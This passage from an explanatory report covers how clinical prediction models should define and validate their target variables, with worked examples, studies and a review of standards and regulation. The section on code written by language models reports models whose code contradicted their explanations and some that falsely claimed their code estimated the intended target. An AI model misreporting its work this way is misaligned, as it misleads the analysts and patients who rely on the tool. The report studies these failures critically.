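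But the line is straight only if all three hospitals choose patients in the same way. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the asthmatic patients have severe pneumonia, and that each hospital gives intensive care to its severe cases first. A hospital that sends 50% of its patients to intensive care has a death rate of 8.0%, and one that sends 90% has a rate of 5.6%. The line through those two points gives a ward risk of 11% when extended to 0%, although the true risk is still 20%, and no one could detect the mistake from the two death rates alone.

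The analogy between physics and medicine is weaker here. Physicists have a theory of how density affects frequency, and they can change the density in one clock while keeping its other conditions steady. Doctors can seldom draw on such a theory or run such an experiment. Physicists also agree on the definition of the second, whereas patients and administrators may want different targets.

Tal acknowledges several differences, the most serious of which seems to be that a machine-learning model represents the data and not the process that produced them. A metrologist's model of a clock describes what disturbs the atoms, but a model trained on pneumonia records doesn't describe how doctors chose patients for intensive care, so someone has to supply that description. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, recommends comparing estimates from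 different methods. This can expose a mistake in one method, but methods that lack the same information can all be wrong.

The analogy is most useful as a guide to reporting. In the earlier example, where an analyst borrowed the effect of intensive care from a trial, assumed effects between 60% and 80% gave ward risks between 13.0% and 24.7%. An estimate of "about 20%, plausibly 13% to 25%" is more useful to a doctor than an AUC. The range should be wider if the trial or the hospital's dataset is small.

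### Estimating accuracy under a given treatment

An analyst can apply inverse probability weighting to a model's test data as well as its training data, to estimate how accurate the ward predictions would have been for the patients in intensive care. In *Prediction Under Interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven use this weighting to extend three common kinds of measure. The table gives simple versions for a single treatment decision, where p is a patient's predicted ward risk, Y is the outcome, n is the number of patients in the whole test set, and w is one divided by a patient's chance of staying on the ward.

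| Measure | What it checks | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (observed/expected ratio) | Whether predicted risks are right on average | Sum of w × Y over the ward patients, divided by the sum of p over all patients |
| Discrimination (AUC) | Whether patients who die have higher predicted risks than those who survive | Share of pairs ranked correctly, where each pair is one ward death and one ward survivor and counts as the product of their weights |
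| Brier score | Overall error | Sum of w × (Y − p)² over the ward patients, divided by n |

In the example with mild and severe cases, suppose a developer fits a model only to the 100 asthmatic ward patients. The model predicts a 12.8% risk of death for everyone with asthma. If an auditor tests it on similar ward patients without weights, it looks perfectly calibrated. With weights, the auditor finds 200 deaths where the model predicts 128, a ratio of 1.56. But if the test data don't include severity, every ward patient gets a weight of 10 and the ratio is 1.00 again. The auditor therefore needs all the information that influenced treatment, even if the model doesn't use it.

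For treatments that start later, the analyst stops following patients once they depart from the treatment plan and reweights the rest, as Boyer and colleagues did with statins. Keogh and van Geloven estimate these weights from the test data, because doctors there may treat patients differently than in the training data. They also measure discrimination with the c-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. The c-index resembles the AUC but also uses the timing of events.

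The method was tested on 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients, with outcomes also generated under each treatment plan. The weighted measures gave the right answers. Testing predictions of untreated risk only on people who never started treatment made a correct model look worse than one that predicts the same risk for everyone. Patients who die early have no chance to start treatment later, so the never-treated group includes the early deaths but excludes many of the survivors.

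*Prediction Under Interventions* reports in its supplement that the weighted measures were wrong when the simulations broke the assumptions behind them. In one case, leaving out the variable that drove treatment lowered the observed/expected ratio by 0.15. The weighted measures were still less biased than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons in one set of simulations and 52 of 64 in another.

### The liver-transplant study

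Keogh and van Geloven then applied the method to their liver-transplant example, using records of 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. They built separate models for a transplant now and for no transplant at all. The average predicted three-year risk of death or removal from the list because of worsening health was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

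The table compares the weighted results with those of the shortcut. The scaled Brier score is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on the score from predicting the average risk for everyone.

| At three years | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, shortcut | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.058 | 1.060 | 1.010 |
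| C-index | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| AUC | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.46% |

Both models are close to right on average. The no-transplant model also ranks patients fairly well, but the transplant model hardly ranks them better than chance. The transplant model predicts similar risks for most people, so differences in predicted benefit between candidates come mainly from the no-transplant model. Because that model's low predictions are too low and its high predictions are too high, a hospital that used it to estimate benefit would probably exaggerate the differences between candidates.

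The weighted Brier scores are hard to believe. For a well-calibrated model, the scaled Brier score can't exceed 2 × AUC − 1, which is about 56% without a transplant and 10% with one, but the published scores exceed both limits. The calibration and ranking measures are safer to rely on, and the shortcut produced nearly the same ranking results as weighting.

The test was also easier than it should have been. Many patients had several records from different times on the waiting list, and the study split the data into training and test sets by record. The published counts imply that at least 21,949 of the 27,929 patients in the test set were also in the training set. However, the assumption that the data include everything that influenced treatment is more plausible here than in most of medicine, because US hospitals allocate livers largely by a score calculated from blood tests, and the registry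 records those tests.

Lin and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2021, and none had assessed this kind of performance. Despite these flaws, the liver study is a large advance on studies that report only how well predictions match the labels.

### Checking predictions in randomised trials

A randomised trial removes the need for most of these assumptions. Chance decides who receives each treatment, so outcomes in one arm indicate what would have happened to similar patients in the other had they received the same treatment. An analyst can compare predicted ward risks with deaths in the ward arm using the ordinary measures, without weights. If a trial assigned 200 asthmatic patients to the ward and 40 died, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of death would run from about 15% to 26%, so the analyst could reject a prediction of 6.5%.

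But researchers seldom design trials for this purpose. Keogh and van Geloven note that trials often have strict entry criteria, few patients and short follow-up. If a trial enrols only patients whose doctors are unsure what to do, researchers can't use it to check predictions for anyone else.

Predicted benefit is harder to check than predicted risk because no patient receives both treatments. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) compares the average predicted benefit with the difference in outcomes between the arms of a trial, then repeats the comparison within groups of patients. The second comparison matters because a model that predicts a 10-point benefit for everyone will pass the first even if half of the patients gain 20 points and the others gain nothing.

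*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) gives a worked example with data from GUSTO, a large trial of heart-attack treatments. A model developed on patients outside the United States underestimated the benefit for American patients. The mean error was 0.036, with a Z score of 2.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

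A model can also stay accurate because doctors act on its predictions and make them come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. The figures in this example are invented.

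| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Six-month survival without it | 70% | 30% |
| Survivors when everyone is treated | 350 | 250 |
| Survivors when the hospital follows the model | 350 | 150 |

The hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help, and 100 more people die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The patients who already had the worse outlook now do even worse, so the two groups are easier to tell apart.

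Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is deployed, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

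If the outcome is desirable, such as survival, and treatment never makes it less likely in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling, provided that both outcomes occur in each group. The model is harmful if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that benefited from it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was beforehand.

A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on how the hospital uses the model and what it did before.

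| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a tool did harm, however, and few real hospitals have treated everyone or no one.

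It doesn't apply to the pneumonia cohort, where doctors had already treated patients differently according to whether they had asthma. The model would be self-defeating. If doctors kept all the asthmatic patients on the ward because of a predicted risk of 6.5%, 20% would die, and staff would at least see that something was wrong. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious, because people may take the predictions' success as proof that nothing else could have happened.

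*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites medical research that observed this problem in decisions about resuscitation. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case in which a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

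Even a prediction that changes nobody's outcome can stop doctors from learning what would have happened without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from two patients who a model predicts will die. One would have died anyway and the other would have recovered. Both die, and doctors can't tell from the records which one would have recovered.

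### Monitoring a tool in use

A calibration check would expose the radiotherapy problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. But if a team responds by retraining the model, the new model will predict 30% and be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70. It will seem to confirm that these patients were poor candidates for treatment. Before retraining, a team should find out whether doctors have changed whom they treat.

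Good calibration does not show that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if treatment stayed the same or changed only where treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

That goes too far, because the theorem shows only that the model didn't change the outcome it predicts. If the hospital had used its model to stop radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%. The model would have remained calibrated, and 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them.

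So a hospital should track treatments and outcomes in each important group of patients, as well as the model's accuracy. In the harmful version of the example, radiotherapy for patients with fast-growing tumours would fall from 100% to zero, and those patients' survival would fall from 50% to 30%. A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if other care changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model. In the example, 60% of all patients would survive if their doctors lacked the model, and 50% if their doctors had it.

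*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers who retrain a model should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They can do this only if the hospital logs who saw each prediction and what they did next. This reweighting is a partial remedy because patients whose doctors ignored the model may differ from other patients.

Models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment are easier to monitor in one respect, because a correct estimate of survival without radiotherapy stays correct when the hospital changes who receives radiotherapy. The hospital can therefore keep using the weighted measures to test the estimate. But if doctors follow the tool without exception, no one with a fast-growing tumour will receive radiotherapy, and there will be no new data on how well it works for these patients.

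### Does a better target make a tool fairer?

Raising the asthmatic patients' predicted risk from 6.5% to 20% makes the pneumonia model fit the labels less closely, but it improves accuracy against the target variable and helps doctors give intensive care to the patients who need it most. For this reason, Tal doubts that a model must give up accuracy to become fairer.

Tal says that fairness criteria can be part of the target's definition, and that they then become part of the standard for judging accuracy. One could object that he is putting a moral choice into the benchmark and calling it accuracy. A fairer model is then more accurate partly by definition, and people who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about which model is accurate, so they can't settle their disagreement by appealing to accuracy.

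Zezulka and Genin, who take their pneumonia example from Tal, raise a related worry about predictions with built-in values. Such predictions can help carry out a policy that everyone has accepted, but they can't help people with different values choose one. Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen under each option and leaving the values to the discussion.

In a dispute over job training, one side wants to give places to the people most at risk of long-term unemployment, and the other thinks this would waste money. Swiss data suggested that the programmes worked better for high-risk workers, so giving them priority could narrow the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. A forecast of who would stay unemployed under existing policy could not have shown this.

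The pneumonia correction still holds on these terms, despite the objection. Deciding that the risk on the ward is the relevant question is partly a moral choice, but the answer of 20% doesn't depend on anyone's values. A doctor who wants to save the most lives and an administrator who wants to save money can both use that figure.

Other targets work less well. Suppose a patient arrives very ill because she has had poor access to care for years. Her risk on the ward is 25%, but it would have been 15% if she had always had the same care as everyone else. A developer who wanted to remove past injustice from the target might choose the 15% figure, and a doctor who relied on it could deny her a bed she needs today.

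Even with the right target, accuracy and fairness can conflict. If a hospital required the same average prediction for patients with and without asthma, both groups would get 15%. The Brier score against the ward outcomes would rise from 0.125 to 0.128, so the model would be less accurate about what the doctors want to know.

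## Documenting the target variable, and what standards and laws require

Data scientists often choose a target variable by trying out the outcomes they already have. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they chose what to predict. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

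The interviewees cared whether a target captured what they wanted to know, which researchers call its validity. They also cared how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, how much work it would take and whether it would transfer to other places. They were often stricter about prediction than about validity. One interviewee required an AUC of at least 0.7 to go ahead with a project. Validity has no equivalent number, which is probably why they were more willing to compromise on it.

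One healthcare researcher set out to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it was hard to predict from the biological markers in the data. The researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to those markers. The project's aim was to demonstrate a method, and the researcher would have been stricter when building a tool for patients. But for a hospital that wanted to prevent heart attacks, kidney function would have been the wrong target even if the model had a high AUC.

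Another team wanted to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease. Its model predicted test results well, but doctors had tested only people who already looked ill. The team found no way round this selective-labels problem and abandoned the project. A third interviewee, who worked on animal health, went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to refine the definition of each disease, and accepted that about 10% of the labels might be wrong.

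Most of the checks that Guerdan and colleagues describe would find label bias or a badly chosen proxy. The check closest to target specification bias is to look for causes of the outcome that are unrelated to the concept of interest. For example, an interviewee pointed out that a patient may spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is understaffed. A team could also look for past treatment, which is another such cause. The interview sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so it shows how these choices can happen but not how often.

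### Choosing among 55 possible labels

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how people choose a label when they can try one out in seconds. The 48 participants were science and technology students who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. The data came from a survey of college students during the covid-19 pandemic.

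Participants chose a label for harm to students' mental health in one task and to their academic performance in the other. They could use one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. Software then trained a model on the chosen label and showed the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found.

Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One version made no recommendations. The other three ranked the possible labels by relevance to the goal, by the model's sensitivity, or by both.

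People who had no recommendations, or a ranking by sensitivity alone, chose labels that models predicted better but that were less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, people tended to start with relevant labels and move towards ones with higher sensitivity. They still rated their final choices as moderately relevant, much as the other groups did, so they don't seem to have noticed how far they had moved from relevant labels.

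Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias" and think that fast feedback makes it worse. The experiment can't confirm that speed was the cause, because all four versions trained models quickly. It does show that the figures on the screen influence which target people choose. Professionals who know the subject well may resist this influence more than students do.

Showing a relevance score helped, but such a score would not catch target specification bias, because a program produces it by comparing the meanings of two short descriptions. "Died of pneumonia" very closely matches "risk of dying of pneumonia", whatever care the patients received.

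### Code written by language models

Analysts now ask language models to write much of their code, and may also let them choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts worked with AI agents. The experimenters randomly assigned each agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose the measure assigned to their agent.

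Zhang and Coston tested whether code written by language models accounts for decision dependency, in which past decisions changed the outcomes used as labels. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. In each request, they gave the model a description of a dataset, a list of its columns and ten example rows, and asked for Python code to build a predictive model.

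The requests covered three settings. In healthcare, the task was to predict patients' costs to help choose members for a care programme. In child welfare, it was to predict whether a hotline would receive another report about a child within six months. In employment, it was to predict how much a jobseeker would earn. The right target in each setting was the outcome without the intervention, E[Y(0) | X]. Each model received seven versions of the prompt for each of four datasets (two on child welfare), 30 times per version, which produced 9,240 responses across all models.

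Code passed if it used a suitable procedure, such as fitting the model only to untreated people or using inverse probability weighting. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses. In the main check, on responses from newer models, its code scores matched one author's in 104 of 105 cases.

The table gives the share of healthcare responses with code for the right target.

| What the prompt added to the basic request | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
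|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% |
| How the programme might affect outcomes, and when staff would use the predictions | 57% | 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the outcome without the programme | 67% | 99% |
| The same, with a fuller definition of that outcome | 72% | 99% |
| The target in symbols, and the ignorability assumption | 96% | 100% |
| An instruction to train only on patients outside the programme, and the reason | 100% | 100% |
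| The symbols, the assumption and the instruction | 100% | 100% |

With nothing added, the code was correct in 0 of 180 responses from the earlier models and 3 of 150 from the newer ones. In the main child-welfare dataset, the figures were 0 of 169 and 34 of 150. Another 11 responses from the earlier models were refusals to build a tool that would rank children. Both groups did better on the employment dataset, with 36 of 180 and 117 of 150 correct responses. Researchers who study cause and effect know this dataset well, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions of it.

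No newer model did well in all three settings without guidance. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in all 30 employment responses and 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, but only 1 of 30 healthcare responses.

In the models' defence, the basic request named the column to predict, so code that predicted it did what the request literally asked. Leaving out the programme's effect might also matter little on average in the healthcare data, where fewer than 1% of patients were enrolled. It matters more in the child welfare data, where staff had investigated about half of the reports. Zhang and Coston built those data so that an investigation cut the average risk of another report from 30% to 10%. If staff had chosen reports at random, the recorded risk would be about 20%, but the target is the 30% risk without an investigation.

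The jump to 99% is also less reassuring than it looks, because only an analyst who had already found the problem could write the prompt that produced it. Besides describing the setting, the child-welfare version included a warning that an investigation might protect children, and an instruction that the code could use the column showing who was investigated but the finished tool should not ask for it.

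### When the explanation and the code disagree

In 60 of the 150 healthcare responses from newer models given no guidance, the text acknowledged decision dependency but the code did not address it. The same happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses and 21 of 150 employment responses. The clearest case was GPT-6 Astra's child-welfare responses, where the text raised the problem in 28 of 30 but the code was unsuitable in all 30.

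Of these responses, 25 of the 60 on healthcare and 63 of the 86 on child welfare included a plain warning that the predictions did not estimate the outcome without the intervention. The warning is useful to someone who reads it, but an analyst who copies the code into a hospital's system may not copy the warning.

Some responses made the opposite and worse mistake of stating that the code estimated the intended target when it did not. Among the earlier models, 3.8% of responses without guidance made this or a similar misleading claim, compared with 8.1% of responses with the three plain-language descriptions. A partial description apparently changed the explanation in some responses without changing the code. Among the newer models, the rate with those descriptions was 0.15%.

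Asking the model afterwards is an imperfect check, and it is safer to read the code to see which patients it trains on. In a follow-up with the six earlier models, Zhang and Coston asked how confident each was that its choice of training data avoided the distortion caused by past services, with the option to answer that its approach made no attempt to avoid it. The models chose that option for 306 of 410 responses with unsuitable code, but also for 104 of 830 with suitable code. Many of the answers changed when the question offered categories such as "very confident" instead of a percentage.

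Code that passed Zhang and Coston's test could still give a wrong answer with real patients, because the test assumes ignorability. The model that predicted a 12.8% ward risk for asthmatic patients instead of 20%, because the records left out severity, would pass. An analyst therefore needs to know that the code depends on this assumption. When the prompt specified training on untreated patients, only 5 of 180 healthcare responses from earlier models mentioned any such assumption, as did 17 of 150 from newer ones.

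The healthcare task used cost as a proxy for need, as did the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' illness. A response could therefore pass by correctly estimating what care would cost without the programme and still rank patients badly by need. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this. They also used synthetic records for healthcare and child welfare, read the code without running it, and did not study analysts at work. In practice, an analyst might send several messages and correct the first answer. The results show that a short request is a poor way to get the right target, but the study did not measure how many faulty tools reach hospitals.

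### Reporting standards

With a written description of the target, a reviewer can check the code against it, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Existing standards cover part of such a description.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Authors should report how they checked the data, how and when they assessed the outcome, why they chose it, and whether they assessed it consistently across social groups. These items deal with data acquisition error and label bias. Another item, on which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, comes close to addressing target specification bias. But it applies only "if relevant", and authors can satisfy it by stating that they ignored treatment. If the pneumonia model had been reported with such a statement, a careful reader would at least have known to check how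 treatment affected the recorded outcomes.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality of studies of medical prediction models. Reviewers use it to assess the patients and data, the features, the outcome and the analysis. They also judge whether the patients, features and outcome suit the question they want to answer. In that part of the assessment, a reviewer could record the objection that death under usual care is not what a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know, but the reviewer would have to think of the objection without prompting from the tool.

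Under the recent STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets, publishers should describe whom a dataset includes and leaves out, how they collected the data, and what errors and biases they know of. Users should check how well their model works for groups at risk of harm. These steps help find unrepresentative samples, but a publisher can do little about target specification bias, because only someone who knows the intended use can describe the gap between the variable in the dataset and the one that use requires.

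Developers of prediction models could follow the stricter standard set for clinical trials. Under the ICH E9(R1) guideline, from which van Geloven and colleagues adapted their four estimands, trial researchers should specify how they will account for events such as a patient starting another drug.

### The EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set rules on data and accuracy for high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply to healthcare tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical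 devices. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules alongside the EU's existing law on devices. These requirements could still become narrower. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allow the European Commission to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details.

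The amendments did not change the main requirements of either article. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases and gaps in their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

That last requirement closely resembles Tal's question about what the labels are intended to reflect. For the pneumonia model, an accurate answer would be "deaths under the care that patients received", and a regulator could ask whether those deaths suit the tool's purpose. Article 10 can cover target specification bias if regulators take "relevant" to include whether the recorded outcome suits that purpose. If they don't, a developer could comply by using accurate and complete records of the wrong outcome.

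Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify whether accuracy means agreement with the labels or with the target variable. In the invented pneumonia cohort, a developer could declare the AUC of 0.55 against the labels and omit the AUC of 0.40 for the decision itself. The Commission is supposed to work with metrology authorities and other bodies to encourage new ways of measuring accuracy, which would be a natural opportunity to adopt Tal's approach.

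The amendments also moved the act's rule on sensitive data into a new Article 4a and extended it to more organisations. Under strict safeguards, a developer may use data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Developers can use this rule to prepare before the high-risk rules begin. It should help teams that need to measure a test's error rates for each ethnic group.

### US guidance and the Section 1557 rule

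The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding. The draft recommends that makers test devices against a reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, and explain how they established that standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard comes from clinicians' judgements, makers should also report how much the clinicians disagreed.

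This covers label bias thoroughly. It also suits a tool for referring patients with skin lesions, where the target is the true condition. But for a tool that helps choose between the ward and intensive care, an accurate record of who survived can count as an excellent reference standard and still be the wrong target.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Both duties began on 1 May 2025.

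The rule concerns harm to protected groups, whatever kind of error causes it. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have to examine it even though race was not an input. The rule could also cover the asthma error, since asthma can be a disability under US law. But a tool that underestimates the risk on the ward by the same amount for everyone may send many patients to the wrong place without discriminating against anyone.

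| Text | Data acquisition error and label bias | Target specification bias | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Covers both | Partly, through the item on treatments | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it |
| PROBAST+AI | Covers both | Partly, if a reviewer questions the choice of outcome | Voluntary |
| STANDING Together | Covers both, especially unrepresentative samples | Very little | Voluntary |
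| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Cover both | Possibly, through "relevant" and "intended purpose" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Covers both, with most detail on label bias | Not directly | Not binding |
| Section 1557 rule | Only where they lead to discrimination | Only where it leads to discrimination | Duties began in May 2025 |

None of the six explicitly requires a developer to state what care a prediction assumes. A hospital that buys a tool can require this in the contract.

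### A model statement of the target

Zhang and Coston recommend describing the target in plain English and in symbols, listing the columns for the outcome, the past decision and the features, and explaining which records the model trains on. A reviewer can then check each item against the code. Zhang and Coston have not tested this advice in practice, but it takes little effort to follow.

The statement below applies it to the invented hospital with 2,000 pneumonia patients, and also specifies the care the prediction assumes and the known error at each link from the target variable to the recorded data.

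| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an adult with pneumonia goes to an ordinary ward or to intensive care |
| Users and timing | Emergency doctors, when the first blood tests come back |
| Target variable | Death from any cause within 30 days if the patient goes to the ward, E[Y(0) \| X] |
| Assumed care | The recommended antibiotic that the patient can tolerate, within four hours, and a later move to intensive care if ward staff would usually arrange one |
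| Second target | The same risk if the patient goes straight to intensive care, E[Y(1) \| X], so that doctors can judge the benefit |
| Intended label | Whether the patient died within 30 days under the care received |
| Actual label | Whether the patient died before discharge |
| Error between target and intended label | Intensive care prevented deaths, mostly among asthmatic patients, 90% of whom went there. Of all asthmatic patients, 6.5% died, against an estimated ward risk of 20%. For other patients, the figures are 9.3% and 10%. |
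| Error between intended and actual label | The label misses the fifth of deaths that happen after discharge. The team adds them from a death register. |
| Error between actual label and record | Clerks left out 5% of deaths before discharge. The team restores them from patients' charts. |
| Training records for the ward model | Ward patients only, because their outcomes show what happens on the ward |
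| Assumptions | Ward patients were as ill as intensive-care patients with the same recorded features. Some patients of every kind stayed on the ward. They received the care described above. |
| If the first assumption is wrong | Suppose the intensive-care patients would have had between 0.75 and 1.5 times the ward patients' risk on the ward. The average for asthmatic patients would then be between 15.5% and 29%. |
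| Unsuitable uses | Forecasting how many patients will die under current care, deciding whether to close the intensive care unit, or advising a hospital whose wards offer different care |
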